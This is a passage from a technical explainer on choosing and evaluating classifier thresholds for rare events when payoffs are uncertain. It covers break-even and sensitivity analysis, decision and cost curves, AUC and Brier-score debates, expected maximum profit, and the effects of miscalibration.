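*Break-even analysis* finds how large B must be for one policy to beat another. At a threshold of 2%, false alarms cost the operator about 34,900 and 377 events are caught, so this threshold beats never flagging if B is above 93. It beats a threshold of 10% if B is above about 228. An operator who can't say whether a catch is worth 300 or 3,000 can therefore still reject the 10% threshold.

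Belani (2009), in *Vandalism Detection in Wikipedia*, trained a classifier on edits by anonymous users, 43% of which were vandalism, so the events were not rare. In a one-way analysis, he set the cost of missing an act of vandalism at 1 and varied the cost of a false alarm from 1 to 50. In theory, the best threshold should rise from 50% to 98% over this range. The thresholds that worked best on held-back edits were consistently higher, and once a false alarm cost more than 30, flagging nothing worked best.

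When a false alarm was counted as costing 4 misses, Belani's best threshold was 80.8%, close to the theoretical 80%. At that threshold, the classifier correctly flagged 17.9% of all edits in the test data and wrongly flagged 2.8%, or 6.4 correct flags per false alarm. The threshold is therefore better than flagging nothing only if a false alarm costs less than 6.4 misses. If a false alarm costs between 6.4 and 30 misses, the classifier is still useful, but only with a higher threshold.

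A *two-way analysis* varies both payoffs. The table gives the monthly regret of keeping the threshold at 2%.

| | B = 245 | B = 490 | B = 980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L = 5 | 0 | 5,500 | 33,300 |
| L = 10 | 5,000 | 0 | 11,100 |
| L = 20 | 27,300 | 10,000 | 0 |

The regret is zero along the diagonal because the payoff ratio there is always 49. If L and B are wrong by the same factor, for example because the price level is out of date, the threshold is still right. The regret is high in the corners where the two errors push the ratio the same way. Two errors of a factor of two then make the ratio wrong by a factor of four, and the regret is several times larger than for either error alone.

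Errors in the payoffs can also offset errors in the score. Dominitz and Manski point out that the decision depends only on the sum of the event's probability and a number that describes the payoffs, which is 1 − t\* in the notation used here. The operator should flag a case when this sum is at least 1, so overstating a score by one percentage point has the same effect as understating t\* by one point. If scores near t\* could be wrong by a whole point, there is little reason to refine the payoffs until t\* is accurate to a tenth of a point.

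### What it is worth to know the payoffs

The value of perfect information is how much the expected payoff would rise if the operator could learn the true payoffs before setting the threshold. Felli and Hazen recommend it as a measure of sensitivity because it accounts for both how likely an error is and how much it costs. In *A Bayesian approach to sensitivity analysis* (1999), they argue that it also addresses what decision-makers really want to know.

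Suppose again that L is 10 and B is equally likely to be 100 or 880, so that the expected-payoff rule gives a threshold of 2%. An operator who knew B would avoid a regret of 16,100 a month in one case and 7,400 in the other. Knowing B is therefore worth the average of the two, about 11,800 a month, or about 8% of the payoff.

No study of B can be worth more than this, and most are worth much less. For example, a study might identify the right value of B four times out of five. If it points to 880, the mean of B rises to 724 and the threshold should be 1.4%. If it points to 100, the mean falls to 256 and the threshold should be 3.8%. Setting the threshold by the study's result adds only 3,700 a month. At a cost of 50,000, a perfect study would pay for itself in just over four months, but this one would take more than 13.

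The calculation can also show which payoff to study. *Calculating Partial Expected Value of Perfect Information in Cost-Effectiveness Models* (Brennan, Kharroubi and colleagues, 2007) explains how to value information about some uncertain quantities while the others stay uncertain. The analyst finds the best decision for each possible value of the quantity under study, averaging over everything else, and then averages the resulting payoffs. Suppose L is equally likely to be 8 or 12, independently of B. Learning L alone is worth about 600 a month, and learning B alone is still worth about 11,800, so a study of B would be more useful than timing reviewers to learn L, even though the timing would be easy.

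Further study is hard to justify in three situations.

- **The range is already narrow.** If B is equally likely to be 440 or 540, knowing which is worth only about 160 a month.
- **There are few cases.** With 1,000 cases a month instead of 100,000, perfect information about the original two values of B is worth about 118 a month.
- **Something else fixes the threshold.** An operator limited to 1,000 reviews a month, for example, would review the same cases whether B is 100 or 880.

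A study of the payoffs is most worthwhile when they are uncertain by a factor of five or more, the volume of cases is large, and the operator can move the threshold. If the study takes a year, the operator should also account for the losses during that year, which the study can't prevent.

### Ferri and colleagues' experiment with noisy costs

The running example has perfectly calibrated scores and a smooth signal. Ferri and colleagues studied misjudged costs both in theory and with real classifiers. They assume that correct decisions cost nothing, and they describe the two error costs by one number, the cost of one error as a share of the total. Their paper calls the low-scoring class "positive", the reverse of the usage here. With the labels swapped, their cost proportion is t\*. They measure the loss as

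2 × [t\* × (false alarms per case) + (1 − t\*) × (misses per case)],

which equals the ordinary error rate when t\* is ½.

In this model, the operator sees only a noisy estimate of t\* and treats it as exact. The estimate is drawn from a beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1, with parameters γt\* + 1 and γ(1 − t\*) + 1. Its most likely value is t\*, and γ measures how precise it is. The estimate is exact if γ is infinite, and if γ is zero it is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so it carries no information.

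Ferri and colleagues compare three ways of turning the estimate into a threshold. The table gives the loss averaged over all true values of t\* from 0 to 1. A is the area under the ROC curve.

| Method | How it sets the threshold | Loss with an exact estimate | Loss with a worthless estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score-driven | Uses the estimate itself as the threshold | Brier score | Mean absolute error |
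| Optimal | Minimizes the loss on the data | Brier score after perfect recalibration | Twice as much |
| Rate-driven | Leaves alone a share of cases equal to the estimate | π(1 − π)(1 − 2A) + 1/3 | 1/6 more |

The first row is easy to verify. If the estimate is worthless, the score-driven threshold is a random number between 0 and 1. An event with a score of 0.3 is missed when the threshold is above 0.3, which happens with probability 0.7. The absolute difference between the score and the outcome of 1 is also 0.7. For a non-event with the same score, the probability of a false alarm and the absolute error are both 0.3. Averaging over all cases gives the mean absolute error.

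When scores are calibrated, a case with a true probability of p has an expected squared error of p(1 − p) and an expected absolute error of 2p(1 − p). A worthless estimate of the payoffs therefore exactly doubles the average loss, as in the second row.

Doubling sounds milder than the losses in the sensitivity table because it is measured from a different baseline. In the running example, misses and false alarms cost about 95,000 a month at the best threshold and about 190,000 with a random one, so the cost doubles here too. That match is a coincidence, because the theorem covers only the average over all values of t\*, not the 2% used here. Compared with never flagging, the same change cuts the payoff from 150,000 to 55,000, a loss of 63%.

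#### What happened with real classifiers

Ferri and colleagues used 26 public datasets and 12 types of model, two of which were baselines that ignored the data. They split each dataset in half, trained on one half and tested on the other, and repeated this ten times, giving 3,120 models. They then tried 1,001 values of t\* with seven levels of certainty: γ infinite, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1 and 0.

A real operator can't find the optimal threshold on data whose outcomes are unknown, so the study also tested a realistic version of the optimal method, which uses the threshold that minimizes the loss on the training half. With exact costs, this version had a lower average loss than the score-driven method for nine of the ten real model types. But the score-driven method did at least as well in more than half of the individual comparisons for seven of the ten. The score-driven method did worst with naive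 Bayes and with support vector machines that output only 0 or 1, whose scores are poor estimates of probability. The rate-driven method was generally the worst of the three.

As the cost estimates became noisier, losses rose gradually, and the ranking of the models changed little until the noise was severe. When the estimates were worthless, some of the crudest models performed best. Under the score-driven method, for example, the support vector machine that outputs only 0 or 1 ranked best, although it had been second worst with exact costs. Ferri and colleagues recommend such models when uncertainty is extreme.

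A simpler explanation for that result is that a model with only 0 or 1 as outputs makes the same decisions at every threshold, so a bad estimate of the costs can't affect it. A better remedy is to use calibrated scores and ignore a cost estimate known to be worthless, which gives the same protection. If every t\* is equally likely, the expected-payoff rule gives a threshold of 0.5, and the average loss for each case is the smaller of p and 1 − p. That is never more than 2p(1 − p), the average loss from following the worthless estimate. The losses in this experiment therefore come partly from wrong cost estimates and partly from the operator's misplaced trust in them.

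#### How far the results apply to rare events

Only two of the 26 datasets have a majority class above 90%. In one, which concerns ozone levels, the majority class makes up 97% of 2,536 cases. In the other, it makes up 92% of 187 cases.

Results on the ozone data were poor even with exact costs. Averaged over the ten real model types, the loss was 0.059 with score-driven thresholds and 0.032 with thresholds chosen on the training half. Giving every case the base rate as its score would have produced a loss of about 0.03. The rate-driven method had a loss of 0.314, which is unsurprising because at t\* = 2% it would flag 98% of cases.

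The averaging also suits rare events poorly. Values of t\* below 10% get only a tenth of the weight, and half goes to cases where a false alarm is worse than a miss. Flores and colleagues derive an average over a limited range of cost proportions, which would suit a rare-event operator better.

The noise model also overestimates small break-even probabilities. The average estimate is (γt\* + 1)/(γ + 2), which is well above t\* when t\* is small. Even at γ = 16, the mildest noise in the experiment, an operator whose true break-even probability is 2% gets an average estimate of 7.3%, and about five estimates in six are too high. The noise therefore mostly makes the operator undervalue catches. In the running example, noise at this level would cost about 24,000 a month on average, or 16% of the payoff, compared with 5% when the payoff ratio is wrong by a factor of two. Even the mildest noise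 in the experiment is thus too strong to represent an operator with a reasonable rough estimate of the costs.

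## How can models be compared when the payoffs are known only within a range?

One detector may be better at low thresholds and another at high ones, so an operator who is unsure of the payoffs may also be unsure which detector to use. Suppose the operator in the running example could replace the classifier with a rule that has no threshold, such as a list of known bad accounts. Each month the rule flags 225 of the 500 events and 199 of the 99,500 non-events. With its threshold set to produce the same 199 false alarms, the classifier catches only about 176 events. At lower thresholds it catches far more than 225.

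With L = 10 and B = 490, the choice is easy, because the rule earns about 108,000 a month and the classifier 150,000. It is also easy, whatever the payoffs, if the operator can review exactly K cases. With C catches, the payoff is BC − L(K − C), which equals (L + B)C − LK, so the best model is the one with the most events among its K highest-scoring cases, as Flores and colleagues also show. The tools below are for an operator who can move the threshold but knows the payoffs only roughly.

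### Net benefit and decision curves

To judge whether a model is useful for making decisions, medical researchers mostly use net benefit, which Vickers and Elkin introduced in 2006. Millard, Sperrin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models*, give the formula as

net benefit = catches/n − (t/(1 − t)) × false alarms/n,

where n is the number of cases and t is both the threshold and the assumed break-even probability. Since t/(1 − t) equals L/B, net benefit is the payoff per case divided by B, and its unit is one catch. At a threshold of 2%, the classifier's 3,490 false alarms cancel out 71 of its 377 catches, which leaves 306 a month.

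A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold, usually next to lines for flagging everything and for flagging nothing, which always has a net benefit of zero. Here are some points on the curves, with net benefit multiplied by n to give catches per month.

| Threshold | Classifier | Fixed rule | Flag everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 394 | 224 | 0 |
| 2% | 306 | 221 | −1,531 |
| 5% | 236 | 215 | −4,737 |
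| 10% | 181 | 203 | −10,556 |
| 20% | 128 | 175 | −24,375 |
| 50% | 59 | 26 | −99,000 |

The classifier is better at thresholds below 7%, the rule is better between 7% and 44%, and the classifier is slightly better above 44%. A threshold of 7% corresponds to a payoff ratio of about 13. An operator who values a catch at more than 13 false alarms should therefore choose the classifier, and doesn't need to settle whether the ratio is 20 or 200.

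Net benefits are small when events are rare, because even a perfect classifier's net benefit can't exceed the base rate. At a threshold of 2%, the classifier's net benefit is 0.0031 per case, out of a maximum of 0.005. Some researchers divide net benefit by the base rate to get a percentage of the maximum, which here is 61%.

### Cost curves

Cost curves, which the computer scientists Drummond and Holte developed, plot losses instead. Millard and colleagues use a later version in which L and B always add up to 2. The loss per case is then

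2 × [t × false alarms/n + (1 − t) × misses/n],

the same measure that Ferri and colleagues used in their experiment with noisy costs.

Any fixed set of decisions is a straight line on this plot. The line for the fixed rule runs from 0.0055 at t = 0, where only its 275 misses count, to 0.0040 at t = 1, where only its 199 false alarms count. The line for never flagging falls from 0.01 to zero. A classifier has one line for each possible threshold, and the lower edge of these lines is its cost curve, which shows the loss if the operator always uses the best threshold for the payoffs.

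A *Brier curve* shows the loss if the operator treats the scores as probabilities and sets the threshold at t. For a calibrated model, it matches the cost curve. Otherwise, the gap between the two curves is the loss that recalibration could remove.

Both kinds of plot are hard to read for rare events if the horizontal axis runs evenly from 0 to 1. When L is 10 and B is between 100 and 880, the possible thresholds range from 1.1% to 9.1% and occupy only 8% of the axis. A log-odds axis spreads them out.

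### Which payoff each curve holds fixed

Decision curves and Brier curves always agree about which model is better at a single threshold. Millard and colleagues prove that

net benefit = π − loss/(2(1 − t)),

so at any given t, the model with the lower loss has the higher net benefit.

The two curves can give different results when someone compares heights at different thresholds or averages them over a range of thresholds. A decision curve holds the catch gain B at 1 and lets L vary, while a Brier curve holds the total L + B fixed. Millard and colleagues find that both assumptions are realistic only in special cases. For example, doctors use a higher risk threshold for the osteoporosis drug teriparatide than for bisphosphonates, which are cheaper but less effective. The catch gain is the same for both drugs only if teriparatide's extra benefit exactly offsets its extra price.

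For low thresholds this disagreement is minor, because the two weightings differ only by the factor 1 − t, which barely moves between 1% and 10%. A bigger problem is that neither curve suits an operator who knows the cost of a review but not the value of a catch. That operator needs L held fixed, and the difference is large:

| | B = 100 | B = 880 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| Better model | Fixed rule | Classifier |
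| Advantage in net benefit | 16 catches | 123 catches |
| Advantage in payoff | 1,600 | 108,600 |

On the decision curve, the classifier's advantage at one end of the range looks eight times as large as the rule's advantage at the other. In payoff, it is nearly 70 times as large. An operator who picks the classifier risks losing 1,600 a month, and one who picks the rule risks losing over 100,000. Neither model is better throughout the range, but the possible losses strongly favor the classifier. An analyst can avoid being misled by the decision curve by multiplying each point on it by the corresponding B.

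### The ROC convex hull

When there are many models, it helps to discard those that can't be best under any payoffs. Provost and Fawcett do this by plotting all the models' ROC curves together and finding the ROC convex hull, the boundary that a string stretched over the top of the curves would follow. Any payoffs and base rate define a slope, as shown earlier, and the best model is the one at the point where a line with that slope touches the hull. A model that never reaches the hull can therefore be discarded.

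In the running example, the fixed rule is a single point that catches 45% of events and flags 0.2% of non-events. This point lies above the classifier's curve, so the hull leaves the curve where the score is 44%, runs straight to the point, and then straight back to the curve where the score is 7%. These two scores are also the switching points on the decision curve. The hull doesn't depend on the payoffs or the base rate, so the operator can draw it once and look up a new slope whenever either changes.

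A rough range of payoffs can be enough to choose a model. In one of Provost and Fawcett's examples, non-events outnumber events five to one, a false alarm costs $10 to $20, and a miss costs $200 to $250. The slope is then between 1/5 and 1/2, and the same model is best throughout that range, so only its threshold needs adjusting. With a wider range of slopes, from 1/2 to 3, three different models are each best for part of the range.

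One model is rarely best at every slope. Provost, Fawcett and Ron Kohavi compared several learning methods on ten public datasets, and only one dataset had a single method that was best at every slope. On a dataset of satellite images, the best method changed six times as the slope increased. They also cite Bradley's study of six medical datasets, none of which had a single best method. However, some of the curves were very close together, so switching between models would not always have gained much.

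An operator can also reach points on the straight parts of the hull by randomly assigning each case to one of two detectors. Suppose the operator has time for 600 reviews a month. Sending 79% of cases to the fixed rule and 21% to the classifier, with its threshold at 7%, uses all 600 reviews and catches about 237 events, compared with 217 for the classifier alone. If both detectors can examine every case, combining their evidence into one score should usually work better than assigning cases at random.

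Provost and Fawcett assume that the ROC curves are well estimated and that every error of the same type costs the same. With few events, random variation can push a poor model onto the hull.

### AUC and Hand's objection

Researchers often want one number per model instead of a curve. The most familiar is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which can hide differences that matter. Provost and Fawcett describe two models that rank 100 cases, half of them events. One ranks 20 of the events at the top, and the other ranks 20 of the non-events at the bottom. Both order the remaining cases at random, so both have an AUC of 0.70. If the operator reviews the top 20 cases, the first model finds 20 events and the second finds 12.5 on average. If the operator reviews the top 80, the first finds 42.5 on average and the second finds all 50.

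Hand's objection goes further. Set L + B to 1, so that a false alarm costs t and a miss costs 1 − t, and call the average cost of both kinds of error the *error cost*. (Flores and colleagues call this "regret", but they measure it against a perfect classifier, not against the best threshold.) Now average the error cost over thresholds drawn at random from a calibrated model's own scores. The result is

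average error cost = 2π(1 − π)(1 − AUC).

Ranking models by AUC is equivalent to ranking them by average error cost, but with a different set of payoffs for each model, because each model has its own distribution of scores. The relative cost of a miss and a false alarm depends on the operator's circumstances, so it shouldn't change when somebody installs a different model.

For rare events, these implied payoffs are also extreme. The average score of a calibrated model equals the base rate, so the average threshold in the running example is 0.5%. Half the weight goes to thresholds below about 0.02%, which would suit operators who accept more than 4,500 false alarms to catch one event.

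#### The replies

Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2018), in *Threshold Choice Methods*, defend AUC. They argue that a model's expected loss cannot be calculated without specifying how its thresholds will be set, and that Hand considered only one way of setting them. Their alternative is the rate-driven method from Ferri and colleagues' experiment, which leaves alone a *share* of cases equal to t. If all values of t from 0 to 1 are equally likely, the expected loss under this method depends only on the base rate and AUC. The weights no longer depend on the model, and a higher AUC always means a lower loss.

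They illustrate the argument with a naive Bayes model that ranks cases well but has unreliable scores, and a decision tree that ranks them less well.

| | Naive Bayes | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| Loss with the threshold fixed at 0.5 | 0.510 | 0.375 |
| Loss with the threshold equal to t | 0.328 | 0.231 |
| Loss with the rate-driven method | 0.188 | 0.248 |

The decision tree has the lower loss if the operator trusts the scores, but naive Bayes with the rate-driven method has the lowest loss in the table. For that method, the model with the higher AUC is the better one.

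The mathematics is right, but it doesn't help much with rare events. At a base rate of 0.5%, the expected loss is 0.333 for a model that ranks at random and 0.328 for a perfect one. If every case were instead given the base rate as its score and the threshold were set at t, the expected loss would be only 0.005. The rate-driven method does so badly because, as with the ozone data, it flags nearly every case when t is low. So AUC is a valid measure of expected loss, but for a way of setting thresholds that no rare-event operator should use. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues recommend the Brier score when a model's scores are reliable, and AUC when neither the scores nor the estimated convex hull can be trusted.

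### The H-measure and the Brier score

Hand's own remedy, the H-measure, uses the same distribution of thresholds for every model. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues describe it as a rescaled area under the cost curve, with the thresholds weighted by a beta distribution that peaks at 0.5. This solves the consistency problem, but it gives most of the weight to thresholds that are far too high for rare events.

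The Brier score is also an average error cost, with all thresholds from 0 to 1 equally likely. The proof takes only two steps:

1. A non-event with score s is a false alarm at every threshold below s. Adding up the cost t over those thresholds gives s²/2.
2. An event with score s is a miss at every threshold above s. Adding up the cost 1 − t over those thresholds gives (1 − s)²/2.

In both cases the total is half the squared difference between score and outcome, so the average error cost is half the Brier score. This holds whether or not the model is calibrated. Log loss, another common measure, averages the error cost in the same way but weights the log-odds of the threshold evenly, so very high and very low thresholds count for more than they do in the Brier score.

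Suppose again that the plausible thresholds run from 1.1% to 9.1%. Little of the weight in any of these averages falls within that range.

| Measure | Thresholds it averages over | Weight between 1.1% and 9.1% |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | The model's own scores | 5% |
| H-measure | All, mostly near 50% | 2% |
| Brier score | All, equally | 8% |

Assel and colleagues criticized the Brier score on these grounds in 2017, and proposed comparing medical models by net benefit instead.

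### The clipped Brier score

Flores and colleagues accept the criticism but keep the average, restricting it to the thresholds that somebody might actually use. If these run from a to b, *clipping* a score means raising it to a if it is lower and reducing it to b if it is higher. With y = 1 for an event and 0 for a non-event, the average error cost over the range is

[mean of (y − clipped s)² − mean of (y − clipped y)²] / (2(b − a)).

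The proof is the one above, with the sums running only from a to b. The published theorem omits the 2 in the denominator, although the published proof includes it. The omission doesn't affect the ranking of models.

Clipping ignores differences that can't change a decision. If the thresholds run from 2% to 10%, a case that scores 30% and one that scores 90% are both flagged at every threshold, so clipping treats them the same. Differences between scores inside the range still count, because they can determine which operators would flag the case.

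To test the measure, Flores and colleagues recreated Assel and colleagues' simulated data, in which 20% of patients have the disease. Here are four of the eight policies they compared. Lower is better for both Brier scores, and higher for net benefit.

| Policy | Brier score | Net benefit at 5% | Net benefit at 20% | Clipped Brier score, 5% to 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly sensitive test | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
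| Well-calibrated model | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Highly specific test | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Treat nobody | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.35 |

The ordinary Brier score ranks the sensitive test far below treating nobody, even though the test has the highest net benefit at a 5% threshold. The clipped score ranks the test first, and its ranking of all eight policies is almost the same as the ranking by net benefit at 5%. The exception is treating everybody, which does well at 5% but has no net benefit at 20%.

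#### The breast-cancer case

Flores and colleagues then applied the clipped score to a disagreement about when to offer women the preventive drug tamoxifen. The long-standing threshold is a 1.66% cancer risk, but the US Preventive Services Task Force now recommends 3%. The researchers compared four models on data from an American screening consortium: two logistic regressions (one including breast density), boosted trees, and boosted trees trained with an internal threshold of 2%.

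| | Three ordinary models | Boosted trees trained for 2% |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.574 to 0.606 | 0.591 |
| Brier score | 0.0263 | 0.0415 |
| Clipped Brier score, 1.66% to 3% | 0.000662 | 0.000545 |

The trees trained for 2% are clearly the worst when judged over all thresholds, but they are the best over the disputed range, where their error cost is 18% lower than the others'. A researcher choosing by the ordinary Brier score would have discarded the most useful model. Flores and colleagues report that this result doesn't depend on the exact ends of the range.

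The comparison leaves out the policy of flagging every woman and offering her the drug. The clipped scores in the table are the difference between the two squared errors before dividing by 2(b − a). On that scale, this policy scores (1 − π)(b² − a²), which is at most 0.000624 and better than all three ordinary models. The trees trained for 2% improve on it by at most 13%. The case is therefore good evidence that the range of thresholds can reverse a ranking, but weaker evidence that these models are worth using.

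#### What researchers report

Few papers report measures of this kind. In their survey of 2,610 papers, Flores and colleagues found that fewer than 15% of those on binary classifiers reported a Brier score or log loss. At ICML, fewer than 5% did. At the third conference, CHIL, which covers machine learning for health, 79% reported AUC and 34% reported accuracy.

Flores and colleagues conclude that most researchers use measures unsuited to their problems. The counts are fairly reliable, since a stronger language model confirmed the overall pattern and people checked a handful of papers. But the conclusion also requires knowing how each classifier would be used. The stronger model classified most papers as involving independent decisions, not a fixed number of flags. Flores and colleagues left this result out of their summary because the classification required more complex reasoning.

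#### The hidden assumption about stakes

The clipped score solves the problem of implausible thresholds, but it still holds L + B fixed. When reviewing costs the same for events and non-events, L + B is the harm from a missed event. The clipped score therefore suits an operator who knows the harm but is unsure what acting costs. Flores and colleagues list this as a limitation of their method.

The clipped Brier score can pick the wrong model for an operator who must set a single threshold without knowing the exact payoffs. Suppose L is 10 and B is equally likely to be anywhere from 20 to 490, so the thresholds run from 33% down to 2%. The fixed rule is better by the clipped Brier score, with an average error cost 7% lower than the classifier's. But if the operator sets a single threshold using the mean of B, which is 255, the classifier earns about 65,800 a month and the rule earns 55,400.

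The clipped score is flawed because it counts all thresholds between 2% and 33% equally, even though most of them correspond to low values of B, for which there is little to gain or lose. If L is fixed and B is spread evenly over its range, the correct weight on a threshold t is proportional to 1/t³, so a threshold of 2% should count 125 times as much as one of 10%.

### Expected maximum profit

Business researchers avoid the problem of unequal stakes by averaging profits in money. Verbeke and colleagues describe a measure called *expected maximum profit*, which Verbraken and colleagues proposed for payoffs that are uncertain or that vary. The analyst specifies a probability distribution for the payoffs and then proceeds as follows:

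1. Draw a set of payoffs from the distribution.
2. Find the threshold that earns the most with those payoffs, and record the profit.
3. Repeat for all possible payoffs, and average the profits by their probabilities.

Step 2 picks the best threshold for each draw, as though the operator learned the payoffs before acting. When L is 10 and B is equally likely to be 100 or 880, the classifier's best payoffs are 18,900 and 304,600, so its expected maximum profit is about 161,700 a month. But an operator who doesn't know B has to use one threshold for both cases, and the best single threshold earns 150,000 on average. Expected maximum profit therefore overstates what the operator can earn by about 11,800, the value of knowing B.

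The overstatement matters because it differs between models. Another fixed rule, for example, catches 350 events and raises 1,650 false alarms. It earns 18,500 if B is 100 and 291,500 if B is 880.

| | Expected maximum profit | Average payoff if B stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 161,700 | 150,000 |
| New fixed rule | 155,000 | 155,000 |

The classifier ranks first on expected maximum profit, but an operator who never learns B would earn 5,000 a month more with the rule. The measure includes the gain from adjusting the classifier's threshold even when the operator doesn't know which way to adjust it.

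The measure is correct when the payoffs vary but the operator knows them before setting the threshold. A bank might pay investigators a different rate each month but know each rate in advance. In the customer-retention example, however, the uncertain quantity was the chance that a customer about to leave would accept the offer, which a company usually learns only from the results of the campaign.

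Cost curves, the H-measure and both versions of the Brier score also let the threshold vary with the payoffs. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues say explicitly that the payoffs may be unknown when the analyst compares the models, but that somebody must know them when using the chosen one. This condition is reasonable for the breast-cancer drug, because each woman and her doctor can choose their own threshold, but not for an operator who will be just as unsure of B next year.

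For that operator, the analyst can compare the models at the single threshold E[L]/(E[L] + E[B]) instead of averaging over thresholds, because expected payoff depends only on the mean payoffs. If the scores aren't calibrated, the analyst can compare the models at each one's best threshold for those means. In the running example the single threshold is 2%, where the classifier beats the original fixed rule by 85 catches a month. The analyst can use the rest of the decision curve to check how sensitive this result is to the means. The mean of B would have to fall from 490 to about 133 before the original rule became the better choice.

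## What does a miscalibrated score do to the threshold?

The break-even probability of 2% applies to true probabilities. If a classifier's scores are miscalibrated, an operator who applies 2% to them is using a different threshold on the true probability.

Suppose the classifier in the running example ranks cases as before but reports odds that are three times too high. A case with true odds of 1 to 147, a probability of 0.68%, then gets odds of 3 to 147, a score of 2%. With the threshold still at 2%, the operator flags every case with a true probability of at least 0.68% and earns 128,500 a month, 14% less than the original 150,000. The operator can correct for this by tripling the break-even odds as well. They become 3 to 49, which puts the threshold at a reported score of 5.8%.

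| Reported odds | True probability at a score of 2% | Loss from keeping the threshold at 2% | Correct threshold for the reported score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three times too high | 0.68% | 14% | 5.8% |
| Twice too high | 1.0% | 5.4% | 3.9% |
| Correct | 2.0% | 0 | 2.0% |
| Half the true odds | 3.9% | 4.4% | 1.0% |
| A third of the true odds | 5.8% | 10% | 0.68% |

A wrong payoff ratio causes the same losses, because tripling all the odds changes the same decisions as valuing a catch at three times its true value.

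Using a miscalibrated model can be worse than using no model. *Decision-Making under Miscalibration* (Rothblum and Yona, 2022) cites a study by Collins and Altman of a heart-risk score used on British general-practice patients. The score overstated the patients' risk, and using it did more harm than good at thresholds of about 20% and higher.

Miscalibration is more likely when events are rare. *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification* (2025) reports simulations with 1,000 training cases and 500 features in which predicted probabilities became more inflated as events became rarer.

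### Only some errors cost money

Calculating the loss from miscalibration requires the calibration curve c(s), the share of events among cases with a reported score of s. The earlier formula for the loss from a wrong decision applies, with c(s) as the true probability. Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that each mishandled case loses (L + B) × |c(s) − t\*| on average and that miscalibration causes no loss on the other cases.

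With the tripled odds, a case that scores 3% has a true probability of only 1.02%, so flagging it loses 500 × 0.0098, or 4.9 units. A case that scores 10% has a true probability of 3.6%, so flagging it is still right and the miscalibration causes no loss. All of the loss comes from cases with reported scores between 2% and 5.8%. There are about 5,040 of them a month, including 58 events, and flagging them loses an average of 4.3 units each.

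A badly miscalibrated model can therefore be harmless. A model that doubles every true probability of 2% or more and halves every lower one gets almost every score wrong, but an operator with a threshold of 2% makes the same decisions as with perfect scores. Perez-Lebel and colleagues also prove that only a calibrated model avoids such losses at *every* possible threshold. A company that sells scores to customers with different payoffs therefore needs calibration throughout the range, while a single operator only needs each score to be on the correct side of t\*.

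### Recalibrate, or move the threshold?

An operator who knows the calibration curve can replace each score s with c(s) and keep the threshold at 2%. Or the operator can keep the original scores and move the threshold to the score at which c(s) reaches 2%, which is 5.8% with the tripled odds.

Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that both methods are equally good if the calibration curve never falls as the score rises. The proof is short. Let s₀ be the score at which the curve reaches t\*. Since the curve never falls, cases above s₀ have a true frequency of at least t\*, and cases below s₀ have a frequency of at most t\*. So the new threshold puts every case on the correct side. (If the curve is flat at exactly t\*, the two methods may treat some cases differently, but flagging those cases neither gains nor loses anything.)

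Moving the threshold takes as much data as recalibrating the score, because the operator still has to learn where the calibration curve crosses t\*. Recalibration is more convenient if the payoffs change often, since the operator can apply each new t\* directly. It also works when the curve dips. Suppose a shop's own test orders tend to score between 6% and 8%, so that only 1% of the cases in that range are fraudulent. With a recalibrated score, the operator could flag cases on both sides of that range without flagging those inside it, which no single threshold on the original score can do.

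### Why average calibration error says little about rare events

Analysts usually summarize miscalibration with expected calibration error. They sort cases into bins by score, take the absolute difference between the average score and the event frequency in each bin, and average these differences, weighting each bin by its share of the cases. According to *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025), the estimate for a bin with few cases has very high variance.

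A more basic problem for rare events is that a useless model can have a very low calibration error. In the running example, a model that gives every case a score of 0 has an error of only 0.005, the base rate, and one that gives every case a score of 0.5% has no error. The classifier with tripled odds has an error of about 0.0064, so it looks worse than the all-zero model, even though it earns 128,500 a month and the all-zero model earns nothing.

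This also happens in practice. *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (Manokhin and Grønhaug, 2026) compared 21 models on tabular data, including one that predicted only the average frequency of each class. That model had the best average rank, 3.16, on a measure related to expected calibration error.

The bins can also hide the problem. With ten bins of equal width, the first covers scores from 0 to 10%, which includes 99% of the cases in the running example. We can't tell from an average over that bin whether scores of 2% are calibrated.

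Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025), in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, prove that the loss per case from trusting the scores is at most (L + B) times the true average calibration error. But for the model that always answers 0, that limit is 250,000 a month, slightly more than a perfect classifier would earn. To guarantee a loss below 5,000 a month, the average error would have to be below 0.0001. Rossellini and colleagues also show that it is often impossible to estimate this error reliably from data.

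#### Checking calibration near the threshold

Rossellini and colleagues propose measuring calibration over ranges of scores instead. For every possible range, they calculate the difference between the number of events the scores predict and the number that occur, as a share of all cases. Their measure is the largest of these differences, and analysts can estimate it reliably. A small value guarantees that no rising recalibration curve would improve decisions by much, although the guarantee is still loose for rare events.

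The comparison is more useful near t\*. The operator predicts the number of events in a range by adding up the scores of the cases in it. With the tripled odds, the scores between 2% and 5.8% add up to about 170 events a month, but only 58 occur. The operator investigates all these cases anyway, so the discrepancy would be obvious within a month.

A cruder check does the same for all flagged cases, where the scores predict about 940 events and 435 occur. In *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts*, Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues (2025) consider an operator who knows only that the scores are right on average within each group of cases that receives the same decision. They prove that no other rule guarantees this operator a higher expected payoff than acting on the scores as they are. Recalibration could still improve the decisions, because errors in opposite directions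 can cancel within a group.

Scores that are too low are harder to detect, because the cases the operator should have flagged fall below the threshold, where nobody investigates them. To find the error, the operator has to review a random sample of cases that score just under 2%.

### When unlike cases share a score

A calibrated score is right on average, but cases with the same score can have very different true probabilities. Suppose 1,000 cases score 3%, and 30 of them are events, so the score is calibrated. Half the cases come from established customers, with a true probability of 1%, and half from new customers, with a true probability of 5%. Flagging all 1,000 gains 5,000 units on average. Flagging only the new customers would gain 7,500, because flagging an established customer loses 5 units on average.

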